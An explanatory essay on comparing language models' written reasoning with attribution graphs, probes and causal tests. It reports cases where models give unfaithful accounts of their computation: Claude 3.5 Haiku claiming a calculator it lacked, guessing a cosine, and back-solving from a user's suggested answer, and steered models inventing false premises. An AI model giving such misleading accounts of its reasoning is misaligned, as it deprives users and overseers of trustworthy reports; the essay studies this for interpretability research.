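# When a written reasoning step matches a language model's internal computation

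## Written reasoning steps, attribution graphs and the question of a match

A large language model may write out reasoning steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or explain its answer afterwards when asked. The word "rationale" covers both. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can give a different account of the same answer by drawing an attribution graph. This diagram shows which internal quantities contributed to one output and how strongly each influenced the next. A reader who has both can compare a sentence of the rationale with the graph and ask whether they agree.

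In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation of a sum with the attribution graph for its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, for 36+59, and then asked how it had got 95. The model wrote that it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph instead shows parallel pathways for the sum's rough size and its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model lacks insight into its own arithmetic.

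That conclusion is probably right, and most readers will accept it readily, but justifying it is harder. It requires comparing a three-word clause with a graph that, even after heavy trimming, often has hundreds of nodes, many with labels that a researcher chose by hand, and tens of thousands of edges. Neither the clause nor the graph determines what counts as agreement between them. That depends largely on what an attribution graph is, which needs some explanation.

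### The forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run through the network is called a forward pass.

The usual picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. From there a running vector, the residual stream, goes up through the layers at each token position, and every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network made of neurons) process information within a single position. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in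 *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly shortened, for layer $l$ and token position $t$:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads $h$, each of which can use information from all positions up to $t$. The MLP uses only position $t$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities.

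Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A late layer can therefore use the output of a much earlier one directly. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of the early layer by the input weights of the late one and call the product a "virtual weight". They also divide an attention head into a query-key part, which determines which positions the head takes information from, and an output-value part, which determines what information it takes.

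A language model produces one token per forward pass, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. Intermediate steps can occur across passes, with the written words carrying a result forward, but they can also occur between lower and higher layers within a single pass, without appearing in the text. When Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it wrote "Austin" without first writing "Texas", yet they found that an internal representation of Texas was active during the computation.

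An attribution graph covers one predicted token, and so one forward pass. A model takes many passes to write a sentence of a rationale, and the sentence may well describe some other pass, such as the one that produced the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces graphs for selected tokens of the reasoning and condenses them into compact sentence-level graphs. Before comparing a sentence with a graph, a researcher has to decide which pass or passes the sentence describes (its target computation).

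### Features, transcoders and the replacement model

A typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Neurons therefore make poor nodes in an attribution graph, so researchers look for features instead. Features are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often respond to something a person can name.

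A transcoder supplies features and a stand-in for an MLP layer at the same time. It is a wider network that researchers train to give the same output as the MLP for the same input, with few units active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues define it, for an MLP input $x$, as

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how active the feature is on this input. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by that activity. Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$, so the transcoder pays for every departure from the real MLP and also for every bit of activity, at a rate set by $\lambda_1$. One feature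 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gets its strongest direct input from tokens such as "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", the endings of European and mostly Polish surnames.

Not all features show a clear pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a single transcoder, in a blind comparison with another method, and saw a clear pattern in 41, a possible one in 8 and none in the last. The labels on graph nodes therefore vary in clarity too.

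*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the methods paper that accompanies the study of Haiku, uses a cross-layer transcoder for its graphs. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow. Substituting these features for all the MLPs produces a replacement model.

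The replacement model is a mediocre substitute for the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version, with 10 million features, agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. This figure makes the substitute look slightly worse than it is, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, where the original's confidence was above 80%. To study a particular prompt, they run the original on it, add an error term to each layer of the substitute to make up the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly by construction, but only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function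 at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

### Nodes, edges and what an edge weight means

What the freezing buys is linearity. Apart from the threshold inside each feature, nothing nonlinear is left between one feature and the next, so the direct effect of one on another reduces to a product. An attribution graph lays out these effects for one output token. It has four types of node:

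- embedding nodes, for the tokens of the prompt;
- feature nodes, each for one active feature at one token position;
- error nodes, for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, with edges going out, none coming in, and no label;
- output nodes, for the logits of likely next tokens.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same four kinds of node and adds output nodes until they cover 95% of the model's probability, up to a limit of ten. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) define their graphs with only tokens, features and logits, so the graphs leave out the unexplained part of the computation.

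The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input would change for each unit of source activation if the frozen parts stayed fixed. An edge is the product of the two. Suppose one feature is active at 4 and connects to the target with weight 0.5, while another is active at 2 and connects with weight −0.25. Their edges are 2 and −0.5. If nothing else feeds the target, its input is 1.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Throughout the untrimmed graph, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input.

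Where does the virtual weight come from? For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. That number depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Attention and cross-layer features complicate matters, and the full expression in *Circuit Tracing* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

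with $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ for the layers of source and target and $c_s$ and $c_t$ for their token positions. For every layer $\ell$ from the source's own up to just below the target's, one takes what the source adds there, carries it through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream to the target (the matrix $J$ does the carrying), and measures how much of it lies along the target's encoder vector. Then one adds up the layers and multiplies by the activation. Since $J$ contains the attention pattern of this one run, the weight no longer transfers to other prompts.

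### Pruning, supernodes and interventions

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, which is unreadable, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then $N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$ gives the combined strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This removes nine in ten nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

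They acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary, and other groups choose different ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 95% of edge influence, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* starts from 7,500. The choice can affect whether a written step appears in the graph. On one acronym prompt, the graph in *Circuit Tracing* has 27 nodes at a threshold of 0.7, 55 at the default of 0.8 and 236 at 0.95. A reader who cannot find a step among the 55 nodes should check the 236 before concluding that it is absent.

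Several nodes often play the same role. In a prompt where the model has to complete the acronym DAG, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters for the answer is that the word begins with a D. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into a single labelled box called a supernode. They group the features by hand, based on whichever shared trait is relevant to the claim they want to make, and report that no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce some of this manual work. The boxes in simplified diagrams are supernodes, so anyone who compares a written reasoning step with such a diagram is comparing it with groups and labels that someone else chose.

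Everything so far concerns the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change the activations of a supernode, inject the altered output into the original model and measure the effect on later features and on the logits. They often multiply the activations by −1. Setting them to zero often has too little effect, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

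Some of the agreement in these experiments is almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on the next. Indirect effects are more informative. Suppose that in the graph feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of some word. Inhibiting A will almost certainly reduce B, so the more useful test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's actual output, which are free of such artefacts.

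### A small graph: Michael Jordan's sport

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. After they grouped the features into supernodes, two main paths remained. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport", goes through features for sport and for saying the name of a sport, and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and goes through features related to basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football one. A few supernodes also have direct edges to the basketball logit, which pass through attention heads but no further MLP layers.

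The researchers then removed supernodes one at a time. Removing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" changed the logit a lot but affected the other supernode comparatively little, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the features for basketball discussion, which sit halfway along the Jordan path, also had a large effect.

This model has had only pretraining, and nobody asked it to explain itself. But suppose a model with the same graph wrote, "Michael Jordan is a basketball player, so the sport is basketball." The sentence has a clear counterpart in the path from Jordan's name, but it leaves out the other path, which pushes the model towards naming some sport. The word "so" expresses a dependence, which corresponds to edges in the graph if it corresponds to anything. Sensible people could look at the same graph and call the sentence faithful, partly faithful or not quite faithful,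 because they apply different standards.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

The word itself is no help, because researchers in this area use it for several relations.

Rationale faithfulness is a relation between a written text and the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues call a chain of thought unfaithful when it fails to reflect the mechanisms the model used. In one of their cases, Haiku writes that it worked out a cosine on a calculator, though it had no calculator. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the spread of information through the model's internal states and the gradual expression of that information in the visible text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no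 standard may be unrealistically high for any interpretation of a model.

A circuit is a small part of the network singled out as the explanation of a behaviour. When "faithful" is applied to a circuit, it describes the circuit's relation to that behaviour and involves no written text. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call a circuit faithful if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is disabled. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". The test runs the model on that phrase but replaces the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". The circuit passes if the model still prefers "are". Their score is $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is performance with only the circuit intact, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on the clean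 and altered inputs. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model does on the clean input. They also found that two circuits can share most of their components and still differ in faithfulness, so counting shared components is not a reliable way to judge a match.

Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful when it responds to interventions in the same way as the original. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical), and the discrepancies grow with each later layer. The cross-layer design also risks leaving out steps that the original model takes. On an analogy prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder with separate layers gave a chain in which features for the city and the country reinforce each other. The cross-layer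 version reduces this chain to a few early features. If the original model does work through the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents how it gets its answer.

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, which matches the original model's output perfectly on its prompt but may compute it differently. A written reasoning step that fits the graph in every detail might therefore be false of the original model, and a step that is true of the model might have no counterpart in the graph. A judgement about a rationale that rests on an attribution graph depends on the graph's mechanistic faithfulness, and is only as strong as the evidence from interventions on the relevant part of the graph.

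### Five obstacles to a match

Suppose the graph holds up under intervention. Comparing it with a sentence still runs into five difficulties.

- Text puts one step after another, while much of the computation inside a forward pass runs in parallel.
- A model can have more than one route to an answer, each sufficient alone, so a sentence may name a real route that the answer did not need.
- An ordinary word in a sentence may correspond to dozens of narrow features, or to one facet of a feature that also responds to unrelated things.
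- The graph takes attention patterns as given, which leaves out the reasons why the model drew on one part of the text and passed over another.
- Some of the computation sits in error nodes that nobody can label, and a step that seems to be missing may be in there.

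## Which computation a written step describes

"Half of 28 is 14" is a statement about numbers. It becomes a claim about a language model only when a reader adds "and that is how the model got there", and "there" can mean several places. Like Lindsey and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) defines faithfulness by the mechanisms that the model actually used, which leaves open which forward passes should contain them. There are three candidates:

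- the passes that wrote the step's own tokens;
- the later pass that produced the answer, whose input by then included the step;
- for an explanation that the model gives after answering, the earlier pass that produced the answer.

Whether a written step is judged true can depend on which computation it is compared with. Suppose a user asks how many marbles Sara has if she starts with 28, gives half away and buys 5 more, and the model writes, "Half of 28 is 14. Adding 5 gives 19." A researcher can check the first sentence against the forward passes that produced it by drawing the graph for the token "14". If features for 28 and for halving feed a feature for 14, and interventions confirm this, the sentence is true of those passes.

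The graph for "19" is separate, and its inputs now include the written "14". It may show the model adding 5 to that 14. It may instead show the model getting 19 from the question by a route that doesn't include 14, in which case the same sentence is false as a description of the pass that produced the answer.

Conversely, if the user remarks that Sara must have 14 left after giving half away, the model may copy the 14 without halving anything. The written step then misdescribes how the model got the 14, but the answer pass may still use the number as the text suggests.

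Now suppose the model answers "19" at once and the user asks how it got there. It writes, "I halved 28 to get 14 and added 5." This sentence is about the model and in the past tense, so it describes the earlier pass that produced the answer. The passes that write the explanation may well halve 28, but that is no evidence that the earlier pass did. Haiku's claim to have "carried the 1" is also about an earlier pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation may arise because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do them internally without that guidance. If so, explaining sums and doing them are separate skills, and there is no obvious reason to expect the explanation to match the computation.

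A model writes a ten-token sentence in ten forward passes, most of which have more to do with grammar than with arithmetic. Even after settling the target, we therefore have to choose which pass to compare with the written step. For a step that states a value, the natural choice is the pass that outputs the value.

### Three calculations by Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning with internal computation for three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs concern the computation that produced a number as the model wrote it.

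One problem required the square root of 0.64. In the graph, the model computes the square root of 64, and Lindsey and colleagues call the written step faithful. (Strictly, the text is about 0.64 and the features are about 64, but few people would hold that against it.)

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which we can tell is false without the graph. The graph helps test the weaker claim that the model calculated the number in some way. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was apparently guessing. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Because their conclusion rests on an absence of evidence, they state it cautiously. The model could, for example, favour certain digits because the cosine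 of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1, and their method could miss that.

The last problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. (According to a summary from DeepLearning.AI, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the user also asked the model to double-check it.) The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and it gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4. The graph shows that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed features for dividing by 5, and these lead to features for 0.8 and for writing an 8.

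This finding is positive, so it can be tested more thoroughly than the guess. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in turn, and each time the downstream features became less active. Inhibiting the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for writing an 8 made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and inhibiting those for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

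They also changed the hint. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model got 8 from 64 every time and finished with the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. I find this the most persuasive part of the evidence because it agrees with the graphs and doesn't require us to trust the features or labels.

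The written 0.8 is close to the correct value, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so a reader who checked the step for accuracy might accept it. Whether the written reasoning matches the model's computation also depends on which computation it is compared with. Once "0.8" is in the text, the forward pass that writes the final 4 may actually multiply it by 5. The chain of thought would then describe that pass accurately but misrepresent where the 0.8 came from.

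Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common any of this is. Lindsey and colleagues call them a proof of concept and concede that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand.

### When the answer forms

Whether the answer pass is the right target depends on when the model determines its answer. If it does so before writing the first step, the answer pass may only output an existing result. Two groups looked for when the answer appears, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

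In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which one variable depends on another, such as A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?. Worked examples in the prompt taught the model to write the solution in a fixed form: A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6. For every token position and layer, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a variable's value from the model's activations. They trained each probe on 10,000 puzzles and tested it on 2,000, with no equation in both sets. They counted a value as present once a probe predicted it correctly more than 90% of the time.

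In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time before the written reasoning began and over 97% of the time during it. For B, which takes only one addition, the figures were 50.5% and 100%. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern. When a puzzle contained a variable that the answer did not need, no probe for it was right more than 44% of the time, so the models apparently do not compute it, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can find.

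Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test what the answer depends on. They copied activations from a run on a different puzzle into the current run, one block at a time, and checked whether the model now gave the other puzzle's answer. Patching blocks in the written reasoning could change the answer, while patching blocks in the question had little effect. The 5 in the written step "B=5" depended on "B=2+3" as the model had just restated it, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question.

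Kudo and colleagues use "faithfully" chiefly to mean that the answer depends on the written reasoning. They explicitly set aside whether the reasoning itself follows from something the model settled earlier. In their results, a probe can read a value a few tokens before the model writes it, so the value forms roughly in the passes around that step. But finding a 5 with a probe doesn't show whether the model added 2 and 3 or recalled the sum from memory. The written value can also differ from the internal one. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong number, the probe had often found the right one at an earlier token.

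Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found answers much earlier. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families questions with two possible answers. One asks whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the activations at that final colon, before the model had written anything. Averaging over 500 training examples per task, they computed

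$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the mean activation in the cases where the model went on to answer yes, and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the mean where it went on to answer no. The score of a new question is the cosine similarity between its activation and $w$. They report how well the score works as an AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Chance is 0.5.

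For Gemma 2 9B, the results line up with how much the model gains from writing out its reasoning:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in historical statements | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptability of social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

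In the other four models, the AUC for logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78. This largely reconciles the two studies, and Kudo and colleagues make the same point about earlier work by Cox. A model can judge a sentence about Mbappé in one pass from what it already knows, but it usually can't do a chain of deductions or substitutions that way, so the answer has to form as it writes.

A direction that predicts the answer need not influence it. Cox and colleagues tested whether $w$ does by steering, which means adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations, in this case at every token after the prompt. They compared the effect with that of random directions of equal length at right angles to $w$. Steering along $w$ changed the answer more often for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. Steering along the random directions also changed some answers, and the rate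 levelled off at around 50%, about what one would expect if the model were guessing.

When steering changed the answer, the model sometimes wrote a false premise to support it, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they also steered the tokens of the answer itself, so they may have directly influenced the model's final choice of word. They acknowledge this, and do not claim to have edited a decision that the model made before it began to write. The probes are good evidence that the answer is often available early, but the steering is weaker evidence that the early answer determines the final one.

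If the answer is fixed at the colon, the rationale is in effect an explanation after the fact, even though it appears above the answer, and it should be compared with the pass that ends at the colon. It could still accurately describe how the model reached the answer, despite coming too late to affect it. In that pass the model might recognise Mbappé as a footballer and "studs up" as a phrase from football, settle on "plausible", and then give those same grounds in the rationale. A probe for yes or no can't be used to check this, because it detects only the verdict and not the grounds.

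### Whether the text matters and whether it is true

Much of the research on chains of thought tests whether changing the text changes the answer, not whether the text describes the model's computation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced this approach by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it, and found that how much models rely on their written reasoning varies widely between tasks. The paper argues, fairly, that when the reasoning does not affect the answer, there is no strong reason to believe it is faithful, but the lack of such a reason is not evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

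Jia and Mu (2026) ran the largest such test among recent work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They start with questions that a model answers correctly in several steps, and corrupt one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or by inserting a confident assertion of a wrong answer. They then delete everything after that step and have the model continue. The model follows the error to a wrong answer, points out the error and recovers, or reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error. Jia and Mu call a step load-bearing to the extent that it constrains what comes next.

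Gemma 2 9B followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The model seems to rely more on its own text when the task is harder for it.

But the mathematics problems had corrupted numbers and the other two sets had corrupted statements, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements on GSM8K led to errors in 6.5% of cases, compared with 64.5% for corrupted numbers in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore matters far more than the type of corruption.

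The exact rates are less certain than the trend. An automatic judge sorted the outcomes. Among the continuations that did not end in error, the share in which the model silently ignored the corrupted step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The share of all continuations that ended in error does not depend on that wording, but human annotators working from a random sample put it at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Training also matters. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors far less often, at most 16.8% of the time on any of the three sets. None of the models has more than 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

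Written steps matter little in Jia and Mu's experiment on school mathematics, but Kudo and colleagues found that the answers to their arithmetic puzzles depend on them. These results can differ because only Jia and Mu let the model recover from the change. Kudo and colleagues hold the text fixed and change the activations beneath it, up to the last equation, so the model cannot write a correction. Jia and Mu let the model write the rest, so it can go back to the question and calculate the number again. A model that recovers in this way may still have used the written step in the original run.

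Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, help to sort this out. They distinguish effects inside the network from effects on the range of texts that a model would write if it started again from a given step, and both of these from effects within one fixed text. Their method, AttriCoT, measures the last kind. It removes one unit of the text at a time (a step, or a sentence of the question), runs the model over what is left, and records how probable each later unit still is, word for word. For a unit $y_t$ it then fits

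$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

with log probabilities averaged over the tokens of the unit. Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit of the question ($x_s$) or an earlier step ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of step $\tau$ for step $t$. In the marble example, deleting "Half of 28 is 14" could make "Adding 5 gives 19" much less likely as the next sentence, which would give a large $\beta$. A model free to continue as it liked might nevertheless write the halving out again and arrive at 19. The step would be important in one test and dispensable in the other, and neither result would say whether the model had halved 28 to write it.

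Jia and Mu acknowledge the same limit in their own test. It measures how much the text influences the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation. They add that a model that ignores corrupted steps may still have written faithful ones.

A written step can match the model's computation fully without influencing its answer. An explanation that a model gives after its answer, for example, cannot have influenced that answer. If influence were necessary for faithfulness, every such explanation would be unfaithful, even one that matched the earlier pass in every detail. So would the written steps in the marble problem if the model halved 28 and added 5 internally, reported exactly that, and would have answered 19 whatever it wrote.

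Another experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that a written step can influence a model's answer without describing its computation. When they replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the text. But when they wrote a mistake into the reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronism questions, where the early probes were nearly perfect. The mistake influenced the answer, but it did not describe anything the model had computed, because the researchers had written it.

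The two questions overlap when a step is written as depending on earlier text, as in "Adding 5 to that gives 19". If changing the written 14 to 16 makes the model answer 21, this supports "to that" as a description of the pass that produces the answer. It does not support "Half of 28 is 14" as an account of how the model got the 14. Checking that account requires the graph of the pass that wrote the 14 and a rule for deciding what in the graph would count as halving.

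## Standards for a match, from shared concepts to causal structure

Suppose a user asks a model to add three numbers, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. The model answers 6 at once and, when the user asks how, writes that it added a and b, then added c. The explanation's target computation is the forward pass that produced the 6. What would have to be true of that pass for the explanation to be faithful?

There are at least four answers, each stricter than the one before:

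- Representation: the pass contains the quantity that the step names, here a + b.
- Use: the answer depends on that quantity.
- Structure: the quantities depend on one another as the rationale has it, so that a + b comes from a and b, and the answer comes from a + b and c.
- Completeness: nothing else of importance went into the answer.

Researchers have relied on all four, usually one or two at a time. The ranking is new here and is not an established scale.

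### What meets each standard, and what slips through

The usual evidence for representation is a probe that can read the quantity from the activations, or an active feature with a fitting label. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) starts with this type of evidence, using word problems that a model answers without writing any reasoning. The researchers hypothesize that, within one forward pass, the model first infers the operation (a plus sign from "buys", for example) and then does the calculation. They follow the operation through the layers by tracking the logits of tokens such as "+", "add" and "addition". High logits for these tokens would show that the model represents the operation, but not that the calculation depends on it. To test that dependence, they use activation patching, which can show which components are causally responsible.

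The second experiment is necessary because a model can represent a quantity without using it. Suppose our model adds b and c first, and one neuron tracks a + b but no later layer takes input from it. A probe would easily find the value of a + b, which is 3, but overwriting it would leave the answer at 6. Attribution graphs give slightly better evidence of use than probes do, because pruning removes nodes with little influence on the output. If a node remains after pruning, that is weak evidence that it is used, and only in the replacement model.

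Showing that a model uses a quantity requires changing that quantity inside the original model and checking whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues rely on such evidence, but their example in which Haiku gave a cosine as 0.8 shows why it isn't enough to establish a match. Haiku both represented and used the value in the pass that wrote it. However, in the written reasoning the 4 is derived from the 0.8, while in that pass the user's 4 influenced the 0.8.

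*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal mechanisms. The paper defines an explanation as explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's real ones. A sentence such as "add a and b" predicts no activations, so applying the definition to a written rationale requires a way to translate between sentences and activations.

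A rationale can get the causal structure right and still mislead by leaving out a cause. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates an earlier test by Turpin and colleagues with a question about whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. The user suggests (A), and the model writes, "3! = 3. So the answer is (A)." The model may well have chosen (A) because of the line it had just written, as the text implies. But the text omits the user's suggestion, which led the model to write that false line.

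Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model can't be expected to mention an influence it doesn't recognise. That seems a good reason not to call the model dishonest, but it doesn't make the rationale complete, because the suggestion affected the answer whether or not the model could have reported it.

The most demanding version of completeness among recent work comes from research on self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path for the car. They require every influence of the camera image on the path to go through the written trace. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, with no side channel through which the image could restore the original plan. (They call this mechanistic faithfulness,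 but it has little to do with the property of replacement models for which Ameisen and colleagues use the phrase.)

Their requirement is too strict for ordinary explanations. In their formal version, each step depends only on the one before it. "Add a and b, then add c" would fail, because the second addition also needs c, which the model has to get from the question. A more reasonable test of completeness lets a step use any input the rationale mentions and checks whether it uses others. In the pass for 1 + 2 + 3, one could hold the activations that carry a + b and c at their original values, replace everything else in that layer with activations from a different sum, and check whether the answer is still 6. If it changes, the answer also depends on something the rationale omits.

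How much it has to matter is a question of degree, as with the path that the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport left out.

### Causal abstraction

There is a formal theory of what it means for a model to have the structure that an explanation describes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to define when a simple algorithm is an accurate simplification of a complicated network. Both are causal models in their sense. A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from the others. In the network, the variables are activations, of which there may be millions. The rationale gives a much smaller causal model with two equations:

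$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c$$

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we set S to 9 while c is 3, Y becomes 12, whatever a and b are.

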